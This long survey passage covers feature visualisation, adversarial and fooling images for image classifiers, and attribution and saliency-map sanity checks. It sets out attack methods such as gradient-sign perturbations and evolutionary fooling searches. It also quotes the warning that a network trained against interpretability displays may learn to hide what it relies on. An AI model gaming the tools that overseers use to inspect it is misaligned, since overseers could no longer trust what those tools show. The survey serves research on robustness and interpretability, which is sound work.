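The article reports that the diversity term has side effects. It can put unrelated things, such as eyes, into an image, and it can make images differ in unnatural ways. It also may not separate golf balls from tennis balls as cleanly as one would like. The absence of something from an image is therefore better evidence than its presence. If an image without eyes still activates unit 143 strongly, the unit does not need eyes, but an eye in one image of the set may be there only to make that image different. For the same reason, the cars in the optimised images for unit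 55 needed confirmation from dataset photographs, which the article shows beside them.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had taken the variety from photographs instead. For a class such as "bell pepper", they

1. ran the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through a copy of AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 activations of its seventh layer for each;
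2. compressed these lists of activations to two numbers each, so that similar photographs lay close together on a plane;
3. divided the plane into ten clusters;
4. averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster;
5. started activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

They produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups, where earlier methods had blended them into one image. The images for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network's top labels for two of these images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Real training photographs labelled "grocery store" also include rows of fruit, so the confusion comes partly from the labelling.

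The method returns ten pictures because the researchers asked for ten, and each starts from an average that already contains the colours and layout of its cluster. The results show that the unit responds to these different kinds of image, which a single picture would have hidden, but not that it divides its inputs into those ten kinds. *Feature Visualization* says the method has had limited success, but acknowledges that approaches based on photographs can separate the aspects of a unit more naturally than a diversity term does.

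Nguyen and colleagues also tried to reduce the repeated fragments in class images, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. A gradient step towards "ostrich" both improves the ostrich already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere, and the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers first drew a blurry object in the middle, then updated the central pixels more times than those at the edges. The pictures became more coherent and closer in style to ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object in the centre. But the single central object comes partly from the procedure, so it can't count as evidence that the network has learned that layout.

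The "bell pepper" unit is easier to interpret than unit 55. Peppers of several colours fit one description, so a person who knows it can predict how the unit will respond to an orange pepper. Unit 55 responds to cats, foxes and cars, and knowing this gives a person no way to tell what else it might respond to.

### Adding units together

If single units are the wrong parts to study, combinations of them might be better. Olah and colleagues optimised images for two channels at once. One channel seemed to respond to black-and-white images and another to mosaics, and the image for their sum was a black-and-white mosaic. They also shifted the target gradually from one channel to another. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows a sequence that begins with artistic patterns and ends with lizard eyes.

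The mosaic is encouraging for steering as well as interpretation because it suggests that some directions combine as their descriptions imply. But it is only one successful pair, and the article doesn't report how many pairs, if any, failed. The transitions are smooth partly because the researchers tried to improve their appearance by adding a term that kept the images similar in lower layers and by letting the images share part of their stored waves.

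Olah et al. write that they have "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful directions exist. In their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units. A pair of channels is also a simple case, because hundreds of directions interact when the network processes a real photograph.

### Why the recipe failed on newer networks

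The 2017 method worked on GoogLeNet but did poorly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in the frequencies of the images it produced. They used the 2017 method to generate images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. On average, high frequencies were far stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs. Adding more random transformations did not remove this excess, which they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

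Their method, MACO, prevents the excess. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases. The image is the inverse Fourier transform of r·exp(iφ), so at every step it has the same mix of broad and fine variation as an average photograph. The idea comes from experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. MACO needs only two random changes per step, a crop and added noise.

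To test MACO, Fel and colleagues made 500 class images each from three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For the images from a ResNet, the six recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's and between 20% and 64% of those made with the 2017 method. For the images from ViT, a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%. If several networks recognise an image, it probably does not depend on a quirk of the network that produced it.

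Görgün and colleagues got much worse results from MACO. In their tests, ResNet-50 itself ranked the intended class first for only 29.4% of its MACO images. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that MACO's success depends on details of the set-up.

MACO also limits what an optimised image can reveal. It can't help answer whether trained networks are themselves sensitive to fine patterns, which the previous section left open, because it rules out unusual amounts of fine detail in advance. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, for instance to expose a spurious feature. Such a picture would score worse on their own quality measures.

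### Matching photographs instead of maximising

Görgün and colleagues replace maximisation with a method called VITAL, which takes reference photographs, either from a class or from those that activate a unit most, and records how each channel's activations are distributed over them. It then changes an image until its activations, sorted by size, match those of the references. This discourages repetition, because a pattern repeated fifty times would produce far more high activations than the references do. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target, so that the grass behind a bird does not appear in the visualisation of a beak detector.

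VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's ResNet-50 images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. But VITAL is close to the photographic end of the scale and has the same weakness. An image built to match the nine top photographs for conv5_2, the apparent dog-face detector from 2015, could easily fail to show the detector's response to flowers.

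Zhou and colleagues object to maximisation because, in a space with very many dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet practically every real sequence has about 600. An image that maximises a unit's activation may be just as unrepresentative of the images that normally activate the unit.

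They propose to describe a feature by a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural ones. Of all the distributions in which the average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where a higher required level means a larger β. With β = 1, an image whose activation is 2 units higher than another's becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to it as before. Every natural image keeps some probability. A list of top photographs, by contrast, has a sharp cut-off, and moving the cut-off slightly can replace many of its members.

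They sampled from q with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step they also pushed the image towards a higher activation. They compared this with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and tuned both methods to reach similar activations. Four human raters found the concepts clearer in the new images, which averaged 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.92 for MACO.

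This answers the complaint about extreme images but brings back the older one about priors. Nobody knows p exactly, so the diffusion model approximates it and can add realistic content of its own. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior of natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural inputs that matter for the network's behaviour. Their samples better show how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs, though the unnatural images are more useful for finding an input that fools the network.

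### The strongest image and the clearest one

Bladon and Bent describe a small case in which higher activation did not always mean a clearer image. They studied TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain scans from video, and optimised still images to raise its predicted response in a brain region that responds to faces. They ran the search from five random starts, and all five images had face-like parts. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the clearest face the method produced did not have the highest activation. The optimised image they measured reached a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face.

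This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers judged clarity by eye, used one photograph for comparison, and studied a model of brain responses instead of a classifier. They also disclose that they replaced one of the five ordinary outcomes in the grid of results with their clearest face. Fel and colleagues provide broader support for the same point. When they removed the random transformations from the 2017 method on a vision transformer, the logit they were maximising rose from 3.22 to 12.4, while the images moved further from real photographs of the class.

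Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting several runs to choose the representative image, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. That would give more readable pictures, but the choice would depend on what the researcher expects to see, and someone who expects a face will choose the run that looks most like one. Publishing all the runs, as Bladon and Bent do for the other six brain regions, lets readers see how much the choice mattered.

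## Choosing an output and searching for an input that produces it

Yosinski, Olah and their colleagues optimised images to learn what a unit responds to. The same kind of search can also be used for steering. Somebody chooses an output, such as the label "starfish", and looks for any input that produces it. This often works with image classifiers, but finding an input that a person would also call a starfish is much harder.

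### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier assigns to a class with a softmax probability near 1, which they call high confidence. They used AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits.

Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. The program stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks a stored image at random, changes a copy slightly and runs the network on the copy. The copy then replaces the stored image in every class where it scores higher.

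They represented the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for each pixel, and its results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network of functions such as sines and bell curves computes each pixel's colour from its position. Changing one function can alter the whole picture, and the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
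|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct encoding did poorly on AlexNet overall, but it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The 88.11% confidence for the indirect encoding is close to what AlexNet gives real photographs. Gradient ascent on the class probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which were classified with 99.99% confidence.

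The indirect encoding can produce recognisable objects. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these pictures often matched the name the breeder had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for similar results, but their search rewarded only the network's score, and it found other images that scored just as well.

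Many of the researchers' "fooling images" contain features of the class the network assigns them. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many also repeat one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such networks tend to learn parts and textures instead of the overall structure of objects. The beetle drawings of 2015, in which distant parts fit together, suggest this conclusion was too strong.

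Some of what the search exploits is specific to one network. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images.

### Training on the failures

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make LeNet resist fooling images by training it on them. They added an eleventh class for these images to the ten digit classes, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

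Retraining appeared to work better on ImageNet. Adding 9,000 fooling images to the training set as an extra class reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the extra class. It had learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, whether or not the picture showed an object. A search that produced images in a different style might therefore still fool the network.

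Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that little searching is necessary. They gave an ordinary digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes getting a chosen class by taking a single gradient step from random noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this worked 75.3% of the time on average, from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. A network trained to reject pure noise did so without errors, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled it. The paper suggests that the evolutionary search used to make the 2014 images was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the elaborate patterns in those images come from the encoding.

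### Changes too small to notice

A search can also start from a photograph that the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. An exact solution is impractical, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error for label l. They called the results adversarial examples. In one demonstration on AlexNet, they chose the label "ostrich" for every photograph. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They state that they selected the displayed photographs at random.

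The direction of the change matters more than its size. For one digit classifier, distortions averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

The altered images can fool other networks too. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images made to fool a network with two layers of 200. Stronger random noise caused no errors. The flaw therefore can't come entirely from the particular weights one network happened to learn.

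### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and others blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that linearity is the cause, because even a weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

Let w be the weights of a linear unit and η a change to its input. The unit's new sum is

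w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The weighted sum grows most if every value with a positive weight rises by ε and every value with a negative weight falls by ε. The total increase is then ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight.

The classifier in the first section has 154,587 input values. A hypothetical linear classifier with that many inputs has weights of size 0.01, and each value may change by one brightness step, 1/255. Changing a single value adds about 0.00004 to the logit. Changing all of them in the right directions adds about 6, which multiplies the odds of the class by roughly 400 if the other logits stay the same. Random noise does much less damage because the changes mostly cancel when each value moves up or down at random, and the typical total is only about 0.015.

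For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace the weights with the gradient of the error J:

η = ε · sign(∂J/∂x).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so one backward pass gives the whole change. With ε = 0.25, which changes the digits a lot but leaves them readable, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They also tested a network whose units respond only near a stored pattern instead of computing weighted sums. It misclassified 55.4% of such images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. This supports their explanation of the confident errors, though such networks generalise poorly.

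Later papers disagree about the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it directly, reports that networks are less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones, and concludes that the explanation rests on a false assumption. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) points to plots in which the boundaries between classes are nearly straight close to an image. Both observations could be true. A function made of many short straight pieces with similar slopes is not exactly linear, but the effects of small changes to its input can still add up. The 2019 result rules out the exact version of the explanation more clearly than the approximate one.

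### Patterns that predict the label

The sum explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues propose that training produces these weights because the patterns they respond to help to classify real photographs.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f(x) of the image, shifted to average zero. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change to every image. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour ears over a faint pattern that predicts the label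 equally well.

To test whether non-robust features alone can teach a classifier, the researchers

1. took each training image, for example a dog, and chose a different label, for example "cat";
2. changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat;
3. stored the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat";
4. trained a new network on these images;
5. tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

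They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog, for example, was relabelled as a cat. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
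| Altered images, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence, although its numbers are the lowest. With random labels, the alterations could also have shifted some visible content towards the new label, and a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found a small effect of this kind. Under the fixed rule, visible content points to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned "things that look like dogs are cats" would fail on real dogs. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real photographs.

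This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs can find the same predictive patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The account doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. Some adversarial patterns also mean something to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give, and did better than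 chance on most of the images.

The relabelling result is a problem for feature visualisation because a regulariser that makes an image readable may remove patterns that the network uses to get the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. But the experiment does not show that the noise in a particular visualisation consists of useful patterns, since the earlier work on max-pooling found that gradients are noisy even in an untrained network.

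### Networks trained to withstand small changes

If the patterns come from training, different training should remove some of them. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

the average over training images of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each image, the program finds the small change δ that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the changed image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, a version of this method cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still high, at 81.4%.

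Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarial training also changes what activation maximisation produces. Starting from noise or a photograph, they maximised single units in the layer just before the logits of standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with no blur, jitter or other regulariser. The standard network usually produced something like the starting image or an indistinct pattern, while the adversarially trained one produced recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs. In the adversarially trained network, the same unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and test photographs that strongly activated the unit also contained that feature.

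In a second experiment, which did not require choosing a unit, the researchers changed one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of another. With the standard network, the activations could match while the first photograph looked almost unchanged, but with the adversarially trained network it came to look like the second. When the researchers limited how much the pixels could change, they could no longer bring the adversarially trained network's activations close to the target.

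In these networks, steering a unit through the input tends to produce content that a person recognises. The images are also better evidence than regularised ones, because the search adds no assumption about natural images. That assumption comes from the earlier training, which was designed to make small pixel changes harmless.

However, the images show the features of the adversarially trained network, so they don't reveal the features of an existing standard network. Engstrom and colleagues ran most of their tests on the nine broad classes because adversarial training on all of ImageNet is difficult, but they report nearly identical results on the full dataset. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues call the reduction small, while *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes a drop on ordinary images as a common effect.

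### Adding a model of images

Another approach adds a second model without changing the classifier. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, but not p(x), how likely x is to occur as an image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested in 2014 that this is why fooling images exist. The region a classifier labels "starfish" may be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, and a search can end anywhere in the larger region.

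A model that also estimates p(x) could discount such images, but it won't necessarily do so. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to model its inputs as well as their labels, and it misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples.

In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues proposed using p(x) to make realistic images. They thought that earlier searches had failed because their assumptions about images, such as a limit on pixel size, were too weak. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, express the idea as a search guided by p(x)·p(y|x), with the update

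x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise.

The first gradient moves the image towards the chosen class, the second towards realistic images, and the noise adds variety. With ε₂ = 0 and no noise, this is the unregularised search that produces fooling images. The penalties and blurs in the earlier sections are crude versions of p(x).

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) learns the image model from data instead. Its generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The researchers trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of AlexNet's sixth layer, with an extra reward for realism. To visualise a unit, they searched over codes rather than pixels, which limited the search to images the generator could produce. The images had natural colours and coherent objects, but those for any one unit looked much alike.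 *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) produced more varied images by adding noise at each step and a learned model of which codes are realistic.

Diffusion models later took over as the generator. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced classifier guidance, in which a classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a class while the diffusion model removes noise. Stronger guidance gives more realistic images but less variety.

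### How much of the picture comes from the classifier

These methods can produce images that show a recognisable object and receive the chosen label, which the 2014 searches rarely did. This does not show that the classifier has learned what the object looks like, because the image model, like any learned prior, could have supplied the object's appearance.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe training a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels and then visualising its units with a general image generator. The images came out in the swapped colours, so the generator had not simply imposed the normal colours of photographs. The experiment gives little evidence about whether it imposes shapes.

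They also searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. This suggested that a branch alone could prompt the caption. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. That result would count as evidence even if the image generator were badly biased.

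Classifier guidance leaves more room for doubt. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that guidance can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier, since the image follows a gradient that raises its score. The paper also shows how to do without the classifier. By Bayes' rule,

∂log p(y|x)/∂x = ∂log p(x|y)/∂x − ∂log p(x)/∂x,

where p(x|y) describes the images of one class. A diffusion model that knows the label can estimate the first term on the right, and one that does not can estimate the second. Mixing the two estimates gives very realistic images with no classifier involved. Realism alone is therefore not evidence that a classifier knows what a class looks like.

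Changing only the classifier is more informative. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares pairs of images made with the same label and random start, one guided by a standard classifier and the other by an adversarially trained one. People clearly preferred the images guided by the adversarially trained classifier, so the classifier's gradient affects the result. But the diffusion model also received the class label, so the comparison can't show whether the diffusion model or the classifier supplied the object.

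### Why the same search is harder for text

Tokens cannot change in small steps as pixels can (see the first section). There are also too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and backpropagation can compute a gradient for that list. However, the gradient is only reliable for small changes to the numbers, and replacing one token with another is a large change. Suppose, in an invented example with one number per token, that "cat" is 0, "dog" is 1, and a unit's activation is 4e(1 − e) for the number e. At "cat" the gradient is 4, so switching to "dog" should raise the activation by 4, but the activation is 0 for both tokens. The maximum is at e = 0.5, which is not a token, and rounding to either token brings the activation back to 0. The same problem arises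 with the longer lists that real models use.

A search for text therefore has to run the network on each replacement and keep those that raise the activation, much as the evolutionary search did with images. Every candidate is then a text the network could receive, and a reader can see every change. But the text that activates a unit most strongly need not make sense. A language model could act as p(x) by penalising improbable text, but then, as with an image model, it would be unclear whether a readable phrase reflected the network being studied or the language model.

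## Olah et al. (2018) and later work on tracing a single decision

A feature visualisation produces an image for a given unit. Explaining why a network labelled one particular photograph "Labrador retriever" requires knowing which detectors responded to that photograph and how much each one mattered. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes tools for finding this out and demonstrates them on GoogLeNet. When Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the tools on Google's research blog, they wrote that the 2017 visualisations had been "missing something important", namely how the units connect to what the network does in practice.

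### Pictures in place of unit numbers

For one photograph, a layer's activations form a three-dimensional array of numbers, which the researchers call a cube. Two dimensions give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. In the fifth layer of the 2015 classifier, the cube measures 13 by 13 by 256. Researchers can examine the cube one unit at a time, by the column of all 256 channels at one position, or by the 13-by-13 sheet for one channel.

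Even an expert learns very little from activation values alone, such as Olah and Satyanarayan's example, "neuron 538 fired a little bit". A semantic dictionary sorts the activations at a position by size and shows each channel's feature visualisation beside its value. In one photograph of a puppy next to a kitten, the list for a position on the puppy's head includes pictures that most people would describe as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The researchers prefer pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the length, droopiness and surroundings of the ears they respond to.

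Repeating this at every position gives a mosaic of the whole photograph, with larger tiles where the activations are stronger. The tiles show edges in low layers, and ears, snouts, heads and legs in high ones.

A dictionary entry can mislead if its picture shows only some of what a unit responds to. For example, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, so its entry could show a cat when the photograph being analysed shows a car. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge such polysemantic units and suggest showing several pictures for each. They chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why.

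### From "floppy ear" to "Labrador retriever"

A dictionary lists what the layer detected, including things that made no difference to the label. To estimate what did make a difference, the researchers multiply each unit's activation by a gradient:

contribution of a unit to class c = a · ∂S_c/∂a,

where a is the activation and S_c is the logit of the class. If the gradient stayed the same as the activation fell to zero, the product would be exactly the amount the logit would lose if somebody switched the unit off.

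Here is an invented example with three channels, each already added up over all positions.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient, "Labrador retriever" | Contribution | Gradient, "tiger cat" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Dog snout | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Striped fur | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 2.7 | | 1.2 |

"Labrador retriever" leads the cat by 1.5. The ear channel raises the Labrador's score by 2.0 and lowers the cat's score by 1.2, so it contributes 3.2 to the difference between them. The cat would lead by 1.7 without it. On this estimate, the ear channel determines the label, although the striped-fur channel has the highest activation.

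One of the published interfaces makes this comparison with the real channels of the layer mixed4d. It shows which channels favour the dog and which favour the cat. Pointing at a channel shows where in the photograph it was active. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so the user can also check which lower channels contributed to the ear detector.

Before 2018, attribution usually took the form of a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected the label. Olah et al. object that a single pixel means little without its neighbours, that its value changes with brightness and contrast, and that most saliency maps show only one class at a time. It is more useful to ask whether a floppy ear at a given position affected the label than to ask whether a shade of brown did.

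The Labrador example is still an estimate. The researchers don't report switching off the ear detectors to see whether the Labrador's logit fell by the predicted amount. Max-pooling also makes GoogLeNet's gradients noisy, so for their maps of positions they shared each gradient among all the inputs to a pooling step, in proportion to activation. This makes the maps cleaner, but they no longer show the network's exact rates of change.

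### Grouping the units

A layer has tens of thousands of units, far too many to read. Grouping them into channels still leaves hundreds, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to go through all the channels that slightly affect one output. Adding up contributions by channel hides where each channel responded, and adding them up by position hides which channels responded there.

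Their compromise is non-negative matrix factorisation. It begins by flattening the cube into a table A, with one row per position and one column per channel. An optimiser then looks for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that

A ≈ W · H.

Each row of H lists the channels in one group and their proportions, so six rows describe six groups. The matching column of W shows how strongly that group is present at each position. Using six groups would reduce the 43,264 numbers for the fifth layer of the 2015 classifier to 6 × (169 + 256) = 2,550. In the puppy photograph, one group might combine several ear channels and be present where the ears are.

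The restriction suits activations that have passed through max(0, z), since these are never negative. It also prevents one group from cancelling another. The researchers found that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful than groups made without it, though they reproduce the activations less accurately.

The user also has to decide what to factorise. Factorising the activations describes what the layer detected, factorising the gradients describes what would change the output, and factorising the contributions describes what produced the current output. The researchers acknowledge that any grouping leaves out some information so that the result is small enough for people to take in.

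The groups are also specific to one photograph, and a new photograph needs a new factorisation. A description of a channel, such as "floppy ear", can be checked on thousands of other photographs, but there is no way to do this for a description of the third group in the puppy photograph.

### Doubts about attribution

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say that no attribution method is clearly right, and that there is reason to think all the current ones are slightly wrong. They worry mainly that an output can depend on interactions between units, which a list of each unit's separate contribution does not describe.

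Attribution of this kind is path-dependent, meaning that a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which features are switched off. Suppose, in another invented example, that a logit is the product of an ear activation e and a snout activation s, and both equal 1. The gradient for each is 1, so each gets a contribution of 1, and the contributions add up to 2 even though the logit is only 1. Switching off the ear first lowers the logit by 1, and switching off the snout afterwards changes nothing. In the opposite order, the snout accounts for the whole drop.

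A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. In this example, it gives each unit a contribution of 0.5, and these contributions add up to the logit. But the straight line is a convention, and nothing in the network justifies choosing it over another path.

The researchers think the problem is minor between neighbouring layers, where the relation is close to linear. Over longer distances, they found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution from pixels. They report this from experience and give no measurements.

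Olah et al. have a different worry about using these tools in training. People could look at a network's contributions and reward it for giving the right answer for the right reasons. All the tools are differentiable, so a training program could even optimise what they display, but Olah et al. warn that "this may lead to the model fooling us". Suppose the classifier that recognises sailboats partly by the sea is trained until the interface shows only hulls and sails. It might stop relying on water, or the water detector might move into units whose pictures happen to look like hulls, and either change would meet the training objective.

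### Scrambling the network

A saliency map might highlight the dog in a photograph whatever the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, whether all at once, layer by layer from the output downwards, or in a single layer. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network contains the knowledge that the map is supposed to explain, so the map should change.

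They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they randomised in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S_c/∂x for every pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | The last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their average gradient | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative rates set to zero at each unit on the way down | Map stays the same |
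| Guided GradCAM | Product of the two methods above | Map stays the same |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Gradient (or an average of gradients) times pixel value | Signs change, outline stays |

In the last row's test on a photograph of a junco, a small bird, people could still make out the bird in the map after several stages of randomisation. Yet the rank correlation between the signed maps before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a person looking at the map would not have noticed.

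This happens because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves the image's outline in the product. In the digit images the background is zero, and zero times any gradient is zero, so the digit always stands out. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

The 2018 tools also multiply, but by hidden activations instead of pixels. If the layers above an ear detector were random, a map of its contributions would still light up on the ear, because the detector is active there. Evidence that the network uses the ear therefore has to come from the sign and size of the contribution, not the position of the highlight. It is mildly reassuring that GradCAM, which is similar to the 2018 maps of positions, passed the tests.

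### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random network that responds to any stroke will both highlight the digit, and both will be correct. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the middle.

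They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should depend on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image consisted of two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on this task. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did equally well.

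This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, though, we still can't tell a trained network from a random one using the method's maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that, when the test is done carefully, so many methods may pass that it does little to distinguish between them.

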